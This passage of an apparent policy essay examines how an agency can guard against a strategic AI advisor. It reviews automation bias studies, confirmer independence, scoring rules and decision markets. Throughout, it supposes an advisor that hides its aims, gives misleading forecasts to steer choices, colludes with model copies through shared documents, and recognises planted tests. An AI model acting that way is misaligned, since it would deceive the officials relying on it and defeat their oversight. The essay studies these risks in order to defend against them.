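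All these studies measure honest mistakes on questions with known answers. Shared motives wouldn't show up in such tests, because two strategic advisors could make different mistakes on ordinary questions and still support the same betrayal. Even for honest mistakes, an average correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key so that judges with a common weakness would be wrong together on a fifth of the pairs. The correlation between the panel's votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority verdicts became less reliable.

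### People as confirmers

A person is less likely than a second AI to share the advisor's hidden aims, but may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale with help from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

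| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the first ten cases were meant to establish the system's credibility, and cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Still, if the agency's confirmer let bad advice through as often as the most experienced radiologists erred, m would be about 55% and the largest acceptable loss would be only 22 times the gain.

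AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study in which ten readers examined the same mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, and eye-tracking showed that they looked slightly less closely. When the AI raised a false alarm, however, they were more often right with it than without it. This suggests that an agency's confirmer may be worst at catching the most dangerous kind of bad advice, a false assurance that a step is safe.

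Expertise protected people better in another study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI gave false findings, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the most experienced readers' share stayed at 63%. That result comes from only nine readers and 20 cases.

An AI's explanations don't reliably help people catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a misleading answer from a language model often kept their original diagnosis or did worse on a second attempt, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and advice about an irreversible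 decision whose effects are years away is among the hardest to verify.

Human review can work, though. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. The cardiologists usually noticed these, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. The model also corrected itself when asked, which an advisor that misled people strategically would be less likely to do.

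Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on bad AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. The agency can therefore give its confirmer the question and the original evidence, get a written answer, and only then reveal the AI's recommendation.

Adding more documentation can make AI confirmers less reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by language models overseeing compliance work. Elaborate records of how the work had been done led some models to confidently reject correct work, though the records didn't make the models miss errors.

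### Corroboration that leads back to the advisor

By the time the politician considers dropping the aide, six other sources seem to support the claim, but all of them trace back in some way to the same AI. This contaminated corroboration can happen without anyone lying. At the agency, a finance officer might ask the advisor to summarise the costs of the irreversible step, a consultant might use the same model to draft a report, and a department head might read both and write a supportive memo. Each of them would believe they had checked the matter, but all three documents would depend on the same AI.

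The agency can count its independent sources by tracing each claim back to something a person observed or measured without the advisor's help. For each document, it can ask whether the conclusion would have been different if the advisor had been wrong. A field inspector's own measurements pass this test, but a memo that relies on the advisor's summary of them doesn't, however senior its writer.

Tracing where a phrase or figure came from takes time, and staff may not remember. It is much easier if they mark AI-assisted passages as they write. For an irreversible decision, the agency could also keep one small team away from the advisor's material from the beginning and give it direct access to the original records and the people who made them.

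Consulting a second AI may add no safety if it can communicate with the first. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns that copies of a model could coordinate through shared documents, and recommends against large memory banks shared across a government. The post adds that a second AI exposes a lie only if it is inclined to and is in a position to see it. Even AIs with different goals might collude. If they do disagree, the politician may have no good way to judge between them, and may pick a favourite or dismiss the dispute as a glitch. The agency should decide beforehand what to do if the AIs disagree. For an irreversible step, the safest default is to hold off until someone has checked the disputed fact at its source.

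### Checking a confirmer's independence

The agency can ask five questions about a proposed confirmer before relying on it.

| Possible connection | What to ask | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Did the same company build both systems, or did one start from the other's model? | Choose another developer, and get each supplier to name its underlying model in writing |
| Training | Did one system learn from the other's answers, or did both learn from much the same data? | Try both on past cases with known outcomes and count the mistakes they share |
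| Evidence | Did the advisor collect, select or summarise what the confirmer will read? | Have the confirmer work from original records |
| Briefing | Will the confirmer see the recommendation before forming a view? | Ask a neutral question and record the answer first |
| Incentives | Does the confirmer gain if the step goes ahead, or suffer for blocking it? | Pay the same fee for either answer, and have someone outside the project appoint the confirmer |

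How much each answer matters depends on whether the risk is error or betrayal. One wrong database can mislead two models from unrelated developers, and two copies of a model can have the same hidden aim even if they read entirely different evidence. A human expert usually does best on the first two questions but can easily fail the other three.

No confirmer will be fully independent, so the agency should also measure how often its confirmer fails to catch a bad proposal. It can mix deliberately bad proposals, written as persuasively as the advisor's real ones, into the confirmer's ordinary work. If it plants 11 and the confirmer catches them all, the 95% upper bound on the confirmer's failure rate is just under 24%, and 24% is the highest value of m at which the irreversible step is worth taking. If the confirmer misses any, the agency will need a longer test.

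The agency should mix in sound proposals, because a confirmer who rejected everything would also catch all 11. The test works better for people than for AI confirmers, which may recognise it. The agency also has to repeat the test, because reviewers can grow lax. The test measures only how well the confirmer spots bad advice. A confirmer that shared the advisor's hidden aims could catch every planted proposal and still approve the real betrayal.

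### Rules that require a second person

Some organisations already require two people for their most dangerous actions. The US military's two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The second condition matters because someone who doesn't understand the task can't check it.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement. Article 14(5), set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The article also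 requires providers to help the people overseeing high-risk systems stay aware of automation bias. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules apply to such systems from 2 December 2027.

The Act requires separate verification but not much independence. The explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both verifiers to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Both could be looking at the same match on the same screen, and colleagues may hesitate to contradict each other.

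Two people may also be too few. If each independently approved 55% of bad recommendations, both would approve about 30% of them. The agency could then accept a loss of up to 40 times the gain, still short of the 50 it needs. A third such person would raise the limit to about 72, but only if their errors were also independent. For its own rule, the agency might do better to keep two confirmers, choose at least one from outside the unit that runs the advisor, and have both record their conclusions before they see the recommendation or talk to each other.

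## Turn advice into conditional predictions and decision markets

A confirmer who receives only the advice "replace the payment system" has to judge both what will happen if the agency does so and whether the agency should want that. The agency can separate these questions by asking its advisor for conditional predictions, which are forecasts of what would follow from each option.

### From a recommendation to a pair of forecasts

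Suppose the irreversible step is to replace the agency's payment system. Instead of asking the advisor whether to do it, the agency asks for two probabilities:

- If the agency moves all payments to the new system by 1 March 2027, how likely is it that at least 98% of them arrive on time in 2028?
- If the agency keeps the old system until the end of 2028, how likely is the same result?

A resolution rule sets out how to score the forecasts. It might name the national auditor's annual report as the source and specify who decides the outcome if the auditor changes its method or publishes nothing by June 2029. The agency can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. The other forecast is void because nobody can observe what would have happened.

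A conditional prediction should specify its condition as carefully as its outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order at each. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant may lead them to order something cheap, which helps the forecast come true. If the agency specifies the supplier, the timetable and the fallback plan, the forecast has fewer choices left to influence.

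The main benefit is that the agency judges the goal and the advisor judges only the facts. A successful replacement is worth 20 units and a failed one loses 1,000, so the agency breaks even at a success rate of about 98%. An advisor that estimated the chance of success at 97% might honestly recommend the replacement if it gave failure less weight than the agency does. If the agency has that estimate, it can calculate that the replacement would lose about 11 units on average.

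Groups can also separate predictions from preferences. In *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, Monroe and Waggoner (2024) design a procedure in which members first forecast how each project would affect outsiders and then vote according to their own preferences. The procedure has to guard against members giving false forecasts to get the project they want, or misstating their preferences to get the project on which their forecasts would pay best. For a choice between two projects, the result approaches the best possible one as the total benefit grows relative to any one member's interest.

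Conditional predictions are also easier to check than recommendations. When a recommendation turns out well, nobody knows whether the alternative would have been better, but the agency can score a forecast against what happened. It can also ask for forecasts of early signs, such as the share of late payments in the first month, and stop if the actual results are much worse.

But some harms won't appear in the forecasts. If the new system is going to fail in 2035, an accurate forecast for 2028 can still mislead. The system might pay 98% of claims on time while wrongly rejecting thousands of others. A strategic advisor would look for harms like these, because it could then benefit from forecasting the measured outcome honestly. The agency can ask about more outcomes and later dates, but it will have to decide before it learns most of the answers.

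### How a decision spoils a proper scoring rule

A proper scoring rule is a reward for forecasts that is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true belief. A common one is the quadratic rule. For a yes-or-no question, it pays

2 × (the probability given to what happened) − (the sum of the squares of the two probabilities).

An advisor that reports a 50% chance of success scores 0.50 whatever happens. If it reports 80%, it scores 0.92 after a success and −0.28 after a failure. When the true chance is 50%, those scores average 0.32, so the exaggeration lowers its average score by 0.18. In general, misstating a probability by d lowers the average score by 2d².

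This works if the forecast doesn't affect which question the agency will score, but conditional predictions do affect it. Suppose option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has 20%, and the agency always chooses the option with the higher forecast.

| Report on A | Report on B | Option the agency chooses | Advisor's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 20% (true) | A | 0.50 |
| 10% (false) | 20% (true) | B | 0.68 |

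The advisor gets a better score by lying about A, because the lie leads the agency to choose B. Option B is easier to predict because it fails four times out of five, and the agency never scores the lie because it never tries A.

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), where they proved that if the principal always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts from a single expert. A rule that favoured good outcomes might avoid this, but the principal would first have to put a value on every outcome.

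The example also shows another way a track record can mislead. An advisor that used this trick 1,000 times would have an excellent record, because it would have forecast a 20% chance of success for each option the agency tried, and about 200 of them would have succeeded. The agency would have no sign that it had missed about 300 more successes.

An advisor could come to behave this way even if nobody intended it. Hudson suggests that a model might search for the prediction with the highest expected score, or that commercial competition might favour systems whose predictions come true. A model trained only on historical data might also behave differently once it can influence events.

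### Choosing every option some of the time

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proposes a fix in which the principal chooses every option with some positive probability and divides the score for the chosen option's forecast by the probability of choosing it. For example, the agency could take the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time.

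| Report on A | Chance that the agency chooses A | Average score from the forecast for A | Average score from the forecast for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 95% | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| 10% (false) | 5% | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

If the advisor lies, the agency tries A only one time in 20, but when it does, it multiplies the score by 20. The two effects cancel, so each forecast counts as much as if the agency were certain to test it. The advisor can no longer gain by changing which option the agency chooses, and it loses 0.32 by lying about A.

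Randomising without the division would not be enough. An honest advisor would then average 0.509 and a lying one 0.655.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. They will prepare evenly only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to the ones that are seldom marked.

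The principal can take the best-looking option with a probability as close to 100% as it likes, but it must give every other option some chance of selection, because a forecaster loses nothing by misreporting an option that can't be selected. The principal may therefore end up taking the option it likes least, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

This is hard to accept for an irreversible decision. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the forecasts have shown that the step is certain to lose 1,000 units.

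| Chance of taking the step anyway | Average loss | Multiplier on the score if the agency takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 units | 20 |
| 1% | 10 units | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 unit | 1,000 |

Giving the disastrous option a smaller chance of being selected by the lottery lowers the average loss, but the agency has to promise a larger payment and must still be ready to carry out that option if it is selected. Few officials would do that, and they generally should not. If the advisor expects them to back out, it again has no reason to be honest about the rejected option.

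The agency can use the method on its 99 routine decisions without losing much. If it departed from the advice on 5% of them, it would do so about five times a year and lose about 5 units, even if the alternatives were worth nothing. It would also see how options the advisor had argued against turned out. These results would gradually expose an advisor that had been underrating good but unpredictable options, but not one that was waiting for the irreversible decision to give bad advice.

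### Paying an advisor that has its own interests

The agency could instead pay for results. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies a principal who always follows an expert's recommendation and then pays according to the expert's forecast and the outcome. It shows that every rule that encourages honest advice amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project.

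For example, the agency might offer shares that each pay 0.01 units for every unit the project gains. It charges 0.01 for the first share, 0.02 for the second, and so on. An expert that expects the project to gain 17 units values each share at 0.17, so it is willing to buy 17. The number of shares it buys reveals how much it expects the project to gain, and owning them gives it a reason to recommend the best project.

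But the purchase reveals only an average. An expected gain of 17 units could mean a certain 17, or it could mean 20 units with a 0.3% chance of losing 1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule which encourages the best recommendation can't also give the expert a strict incentive to report such details honestly. Rewarding accuracy about them would encourage the expert to recommend whatever was easiest to predict. If the best option had ten equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast would score 0.1 under the quadratic rule. The expert could score 1 by recommending an option that was sure to fail and predicting the failure.

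If the agency consults several experts, it also shouldn't let any of them sell shares short, which means betting that the project will do badly. An expert with such a bet would profit from giving bad advice.

All this assumes that the expert cares only about its payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert that also cares about the decision. Suppose a mayor is choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and a booking there is worth 10 units to the forecaster. The mayor can pay him an extra 10 units whenever his forecast leads her to choose the park. He then benefits equally from either choice, so an ordinary scoring rule again gives him a reason to report honestly.

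To guarantee an honest forecast, the mayor needs to know how much the forecaster gains from the booking. Boutilier shows that if she has only a rough idea, she can still limit how far he will misreport and how much she will lose. It helps to penalise errors most heavily near the probability of rain at which she would change her decision.

When a principal can't compensate each expert in this way, money helps only gradually. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study a city that spends more on flood defences as experts' average estimate of the danger rises. Some experts have ties to construction companies, and others own land that would lose value. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the experts can distort the city's spending by at least

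(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n).

Here n is the number of experts, γ is the total size of their outside interests, β is the city's budget for paying them, and ℓ is how steeply the city's spending rises with their estimates. Doubling the budget halves the distortion, and making spending rise half as steeply cuts it to a quarter. No finite budget removes the distortion unless the outside interest comes from a bribe, in which case a large enough budget can make the bribe cost more than it is worth.

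The agency also has to protect the marking. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice should influence the decision but never the answer key used to pay for that advice. This could easily happen if a second AI marked the advisor's work after reading the advisor's own account of it. Della Penna shows that honest advice remains the best choice for the advisor if

γ > D + 2Lε.

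In this formula, γ is how much more reward an honest report earns than the best lie when the marking is sound, and D is the advisor's interest in the decision. L is the most that the mark can change the advisor's reward, and ε measures how far the advisor's own report can shift the mark. Suppose γ is 0.3, L is 1 and ε is 5%. The report's influence on the mark then reduces the advantage of honesty by 0.1, leaving 0.2 to outweigh D.

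Raising all payments by the same factor increases γ and L but not D, so enough money can outweigh any limited interest in the decision. More money can't make up for bad marking, because the loss from the leak grows just as fast. If ε were above 15% in this example, no payment would be large enough.

Even with sound marking, the payments soon become absurdly large. An advisor that would gain 1,000 units from a harmful step has a D of 1,000. With 0.2 left over at the original scale, the agency would have to multiply its payments by more than 5,000, and it would then be risking more on the mark for one forecast than on the step itself.

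An advisor would not respond even to that if it wants something money can't buy, or if this single decision matters more to it than all the reward it could earn afterwards. Such an advisor would accept the worst possible score, and the agency would record that score after the harm was done. Scoring can get the agency better forecasts from an advisor that cares about its score, but the agency still needs a cap for one that doesn't.

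### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution to the problem that Othman and Sandholm found is to have several forecasters compete. Each forecaster's final score is its ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores, so the final scores always sum to zero. The principal takes the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best on those forecasts.

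With two advisors and the same options as before, if both are honest, the agency chooses A and each gets a net score of 0. If both report A as 10%, the agency chooses B, and each still gets 0. The outcome is easier to predict, but neither advisor gains because its rival's score rises by the same amount. This shared lie is unstable because either advisor could do better by telling the truth about A. The agency would then choose A, and the honest advisor would average 0.50 against its rival's 0.18, for a net score of 0.32.

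Hudson proves that the principal takes its preferred option in every equilibrium of this game, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules guarantee this. The principal doesn't have to choose at random. If it also wants honest forecasts about options it may reject, it can randomise among only the options it would be willing to take, so it never has to risk a catastrophe.

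Hudson trained models on a simulated task that rewarded them for influencing the choice among eight options, with eight possible outcomes. Without competition, the models' forecasts at first became more accurate across all the options, then got sharply worse as the models learned to steer the choice, and the benefit to the principal stopped rising. When models competed under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and benefit kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The task was very small, and nobody has yet shown the same effect on real forecasts.

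The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. Two copies of a strategic advisor could both tell the same lie, score 0 each and get the decision they wanted. Taking the most favourable forecast is also dangerous when the step is irreversible, because one false assurance is enough to trigger it. If one advisor puts the chance of success at 99.9% and the other at 50%, the agency should find out why they disagree before it acts. Hudson's proof doesn't cover an agency that waits when forecasts disagree, so waiting may weaken the incentive for honesty, but an agency facing a loss of 1,000 units should probably accept that.

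### How a decision market works

A decision market lets anyone with money to trade compete. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999. He later proposed futarchy, a system of government in which voters or their representatives choose the goals and conditional markets determine the policies.

*Conditional Markets*, a set of slides by Hanson, uses the example of a country deciding whether to move its troops. A trader can exchange $1 for two contracts, one that pays $1 if the troops move and one that pays $1 if they don't, and can split each contract again according to whether war follows. Suppose "troops move" trades at $0.40 and "troops move and war follows" at $0.12. Dividing the second price by the first gives a 30% chance of war if the troops move. If the matching prices for not moving them are $0.60 and $0.06, the chance of war if they stay is 10%, and these prices support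 leaving them where they are.

Many markets use a simpler arrangement that refunds trades when the condition isn't met. Suppose a trader pays $0.30 for a contract that predicts war if the troops move. If the troops don't move, the market voids the trade and returns the $0.30. If they do, the contract pays $1 if war follows and nothing otherwise.

Traders move prices because they expect to profit by correcting them. A trader who thinks the chance of war is 40% will buy at $0.30, which raises the price. The agency can keep trade going when few people take part by subsidising an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and adjusts its price after each trade.

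A trader's budget works as a cap on its influence. With a market maker based on the logarithmic scoring rule, a trader who spends m can raise a price from p to

1 − (1 − p) × e^(−m/b),

where b is a number set by the agency. If b is 100 units, a trader with 10 units can move a price from 50% to about 55%. Moving it to 90% would take about 161 units. The agency could lose at most about 69 units in such a market if it opened at 50%.

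Traders who make prices worse lose money and have less influence next time, while successful traders gain both. An influence budget for raters works the same way. Both systems have the same weakness, because a trader can earn money on 1,000 small questions and spend it all distorting one large one. In a market, though, others can profit by trading against the distortion if they notice it and have enough money.

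Refunds weaken this cap. A trader who pushes down the price of a good option until the agency rejects it gets the money back. Chen and colleagues show how a trader can profit from this, using the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market puts the chance of a profit at two thirds for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's true chance is only one third. If the trader corrects only the solar price, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes the price of wind down to zero, the company chooses solar and the trader earns an average of 2/9 for correcting the solar price.

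Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, adapt the repair by Chen and colleagues to ordinary trading. Traders get no refund on contracts for options the agency doesn't choose. If the agency had a 5% chance of choosing an option, a winning contract on it pays $20 instead of $1. If that option has a 30% chance of success, the contract is worth 0.05 × 0.30 × $20 = $0.30 on average, so its price still equals the probability of success. Traders pay in full when they buy, which covers the most they can lose. But the agency still has to give every option some chance of being chosen.

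### Whether conditional prices measure causes

Prices can mislead even when traders are honest. The blogger Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional probability describes what to expect after observing that someone chose an option. This can differ from what choosing it would cause, because the choice may be a sign of something else that affects the outcome.

Suppose officials at the agency will learn whether next year's budget is generous before they decide about the payment system, but traders won't. Generous and lean budgets are equally likely. The officials would go ahead in 80% of generous years and 20% of lean ones.

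| Option | Chance of success in a generous year | In a lean year | Conditional market price | Average effect of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 90% | 50% | 82% | 70% |
| Old system | 95% | 60% | 67% | 77.5% |

The old system is better in both kinds of year, but the new one has the higher price. Traders reason correctly that if the agency replaces the system, the budget is probably generous, and payments usually go well in generous years. An agency that followed the prices would choose the worse system.

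*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an earlier forum post by Anders_H, gives an example from the 2016 US election. If Kim Jong-un staying in power made both Hillary Clinton's election and a nuclear attack more likely, a market would show a higher risk of attack under Clinton even if electing her did nothing to cause one.

Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias and considers it rare and fixable. His blog post *Decision Selection Bias* recommends giving traders the decision makers' information, or letting people who have it trade. In the example, traders who knew the year was generous would price the new system at 90% and the old one at 95%, which is the right order. The agency should also announce when it is about to decide, so traders don't expect it to wait for news they haven't seen.

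Another remedy is randomisation, which Hanson mentions again in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a reply to Dynomight. The agency could commit to rolling two dice and, if both show one, tossing a coin to decide whether to take the step. It would then compare prices in markets that count only if the coin is tossed. A coin toss can't reflect private knowledge about the budget, so those prices would be 70% and 77.5%. The agency would have a 1-in-72 chance of taking the step at random, which would mean an expected loss of about 14 units if the step were treacherous.

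In a safer version, the agency could randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise have approved, but never randomly approve one it would have rejected. It would learn what happens when it does not carry out good proposals, but it would get no random test of the changes it normally rejects.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* is much more critical. It argues that futarchy confuses markets that only predict events with markets that help cause them, and that this confusion would be enough to cripple futarchy.

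For an agency, the bias may be more serious than Hanson suggests. People usually leave the final decision to officials so that they can use knowledge the advisor lacks, but that private knowledge also distorts the prices. Opening the market to insiders would reduce the bias when the knowledge is about budgets, but much less when it involves secrets the agency can't reveal.

### Thin markets and manipulation

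A market needs enough informed traders to correct a false price, but an agency's question about its own payment system may attract only five. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), cited by Wüthrich and colleagues, found that manipulated prices could remain distorted for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little trading. If the agency's market closes after two weeks, such a distortion could easily outlast it.

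Some decision markets judge proposals by their expected effect on the price of a financial asset. Traders set two prices for an organisation's token, one conditional on a proposal passing and the other on it failing, and the organisation adopts the proposal if the first price is higher. MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, began governing itself this way in late 2023.

Whoever writes the proposal can exploit this arrangement. Suppose someone asks the organisation for a $100,000 grant and buys enough tokens to push up the price in the market conditional on the proposal passing. If the proposal fails, the trades are void. If it passes, the proposer may have overpaid by $20,000 for the tokens but receives the grant. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes attacks in which a proposer raises the price without creating matching value for the token's holders,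 and concludes that such a system needs human reviewers to decide which proposals may enter the market. An agency should be equally wary of letting its advisor both write the options and trade on them.

### A trial with scientists, and forecasting by AI

Decision markets have worked well in at least one careful trial. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would give the same result if repeated. The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. Ten of the 12 highest-priced experiments replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced.

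The prices were clearly informative. The two random picks also gave every experiment some chance of being tested, as Chen and colleagues require. But this setting had three advantages for a decision market that the agency's irreversible step lacks. Choosing an experiment didn't affect whether its finding was true, traders had little to gain from a particular choice, and a bad choice wasted only one replication.

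AI systems could supply many of the forecasts in such a market. If the best of them forecast as well as professionals on questions settled within a few months, the agency would have little reason to prefer professionals for those questions. But good results on short-term questions would be much weaker evidence that the systems' forecasts are reliable for 2035, or for an option that the agency may reject and never test.

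Good AI forecasters could also bring more trade to thin markets at little cost. But if several of them ran on the same model, the agency would have to cap their combined budget as if they were a single trader.

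## Weigh the protection against the good advice that goes unused

Any cap strict enough to stop a betrayal will also keep the agency from acting on some sound advice. The agency can estimate this loss by comparing a year with the cap to a year without it.

Following every recommendation gains the agency 119 units if the advisor is honest and loses 901 if it is strategic. At odds of 12 to 1 in favor of honesty, that averages to a gain of about 41 units. Refusing only the irreversible recommendation gains 99 units either way. So the cap will probably leave the agency 20 units worse off, but it raises the average gain by about 58.

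The answer reverses if a betrayal would lose the agency 100 units instead of 1,000. Following every recommendation would then bring in about 110 units on average, about 11 more than the agency would get with the cap. The two policies have the same average result when the loss is 240 units, or 12 times the gain of 20.

The answer also depends on the prior chance that the advisor is strategic. The next table varies that chance and keeps the 60% prior for an honest and able advisor.

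| Prior chance of a strategic advisor | Chance after 1,000 correct answers | Average units from following everything | What the cap adds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | −27 | +126 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 41 | +58 |
| 2% | 3.2% | 86 | +13 |
| 1.2% | 2.0% | 99 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 111 | −12 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 117 | −18 |

The agency loses more by guessing too low than by guessing too high. If it assumes 0.5% and the right figure is 5%, it loses 58 units a year by going without a cap. If it assumes 5% and the right figure is 0.5%, it loses 12 units a year by having one.

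On a routine decision, by contrast, bad advice can lose at most 2 units and good advice gains 1. That ratio is far below the 12-to-1 limit, and a strategic advisor gives good routine advice anyway. The agency therefore loses 1 unit and gains no protection each time it refuses a routine recommendation. If nervous staff refused 58 of them a year, the losses would cancel the cap's entire benefit.

A cap should therefore restrict few decisions, mainly those where the possible loss is more than 12 times the possible gain. A large decision can still pass. At the same odds, a step that could gain 100 units or lose 1,000 is worth about 15 units on average, and the agency would have reason to refuse it only if it couldn't withstand the loss. Milder caps also waste sound advice, since an influence budget discards some of what each honest newcomer knows, and a second confirmer with a veto blocks some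 good steps.

### Quotas and restricted data

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the principal can set a quota, which fixes how many patients the AI may pick for treatment, and can also restrict the data the AI sees.

Suppose the treatment would help 50 of 100 patients and harm the other 50, scored +1 and −1 as before. Treating everyone or nobody then scores 0. If the AI chooses which 50 to treat, and can tell from its data exactly which patients the treatment would help, an honest AI scores +0.5 per patient and a misaligned one scores −0.5.

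With unrestricted data, each place in the quota adds as much to the worst-case loss as to the best-case gain, because a misaligned AI can use it in the opposite way to an honest one. This also holds when most patients benefit. If the treatment helps 70 out of 100 patients and harms the rest, the principal's default is to treat everyone, which scores +40. If she lets the AI exempt 30 patients, an honest AI can raise the score to +70 by exempting the 30 whom the treatment would harm, while a misaligned one can lower it to +10 by exempting 30 whom it would help.

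A quota limits how much the principal has at risk but doesn't improve the balance between possible gains and losses. In the model, a principal who gives the worst case more than half the weight should ignore the AI, and one who gives it less than half should allow the full quota.

Restricting the data can improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose there are 90 patients and the treatment would help 40. With full data and a quota of 40, the AI scores between −40 and +40. A principal who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 values this at −10, so she would ignore the AI. Now suppose she gives it only data that can't single out any set of patients in which fewer than a third would benefit, and she cuts the quota to 15. An honest AI can still find 15 patients who would benefit, for +15. A misaligned AI can at worst pick a set in which 5 would benefit and 10 wouldn't, for −5.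 The possible gain is now three times the possible loss, and she values using the AI at +2.5.

When a treatment usually fails, the principal should restrict the AI's data so that it can reveal clear benefit but not clear harm. An honest AI has little need to know whom the treatment would harm, because those patients already go untreated by default, but a misaligned AI would use that information to choose which patients to harm. When a treatment usually works, the data should be able to reveal clear harm but not clear benefit.

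An agency moving districts to a new payment system could apply the same idea. If most districts would do badly under the new system, the agency could let the advisor see records that show which districts are ready, and withhold records that show where a failure would do the most harm. But the same records often show both, whereas Fudenberg and Liang assume the principal can find data with exactly the limits she wants.

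They also work out where to delegate first. In their example, a treatment helps 44% of patients aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75, and 10% of those over 75. The principal should start with the youngest group because its rate is closest to 50%, where treating and not treating are equally good. The middle group comes next, then the oldest.

The order follows from how much protection restricting the data can give. No restriction can guarantee a success rate above the group's average. In the youngest group, the principal can ensure that nearly 44% of any set of patients the AI picks will benefit, so the AI can do little damage. In the oldest group, she can't guarantee more than 10%, so a misaligned AI can always fill its quota with a set of patients, 90% of whom will be harmed.

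When a loss is larger than a gain, the dividing line moves up from 50%. For a routine decision that could gain 1 unit or lose 2, the line is about 67%. The agency should start by delegating the routine decisions it finds closest to a toss-up. For the irreversible step, the line is at 98%. Fudenberg and Liang don't work out the order for groups between 50% and a line that high, where many irreversible steps would fall. Their model also covers a single decision, so the principal never learns from results which kind of AI she has.

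### Good advice that people already reject

So far, the estimated loss from a cap assumes that the agency acts on all the advice the cap lets through, but people often ignore some of it. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors predict which loan applicants would repay on time, with a small bonus for each correct prediction. Some saw only the application, some also saw an AI's risk score, and the rest saw the application and whether the score was above or below a set threshold. The AI had already taken into account everything useful in the applications, so anyone who overrode it on a hunch lost accuracy.

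Seeing the full score made the specialists only about 2 percentage points more accurate. Those who saw just a yes or no at the 50% threshold were 4 points more accurate than those who saw the full score, which closed 40% of the gap to ideal use of the score. This implies that specialists with the full score were about 10 points short of ideal, so they captured roughly a sixth of the accuracy they could have gained from the AI. The simpler signal also sped up decisions by about 7%, and some specialists were willing to give up over a third of their bonus to get it.

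Men and women were about equally accurate without the AI, but men gained nearly four times as much from it. Specialists with less experience also gained more. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute these differences to how willing people were to rely on the advice.

Judges also override algorithms often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In a 2019 laboratory study, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than a control group but did significantly worse than the algorithm. In another, advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. The review also reports that in sentencing, a convict's age, race, job and marital status predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. Some departures are justified, though, and a 2025 study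 found that some judges did better than the algorithm.

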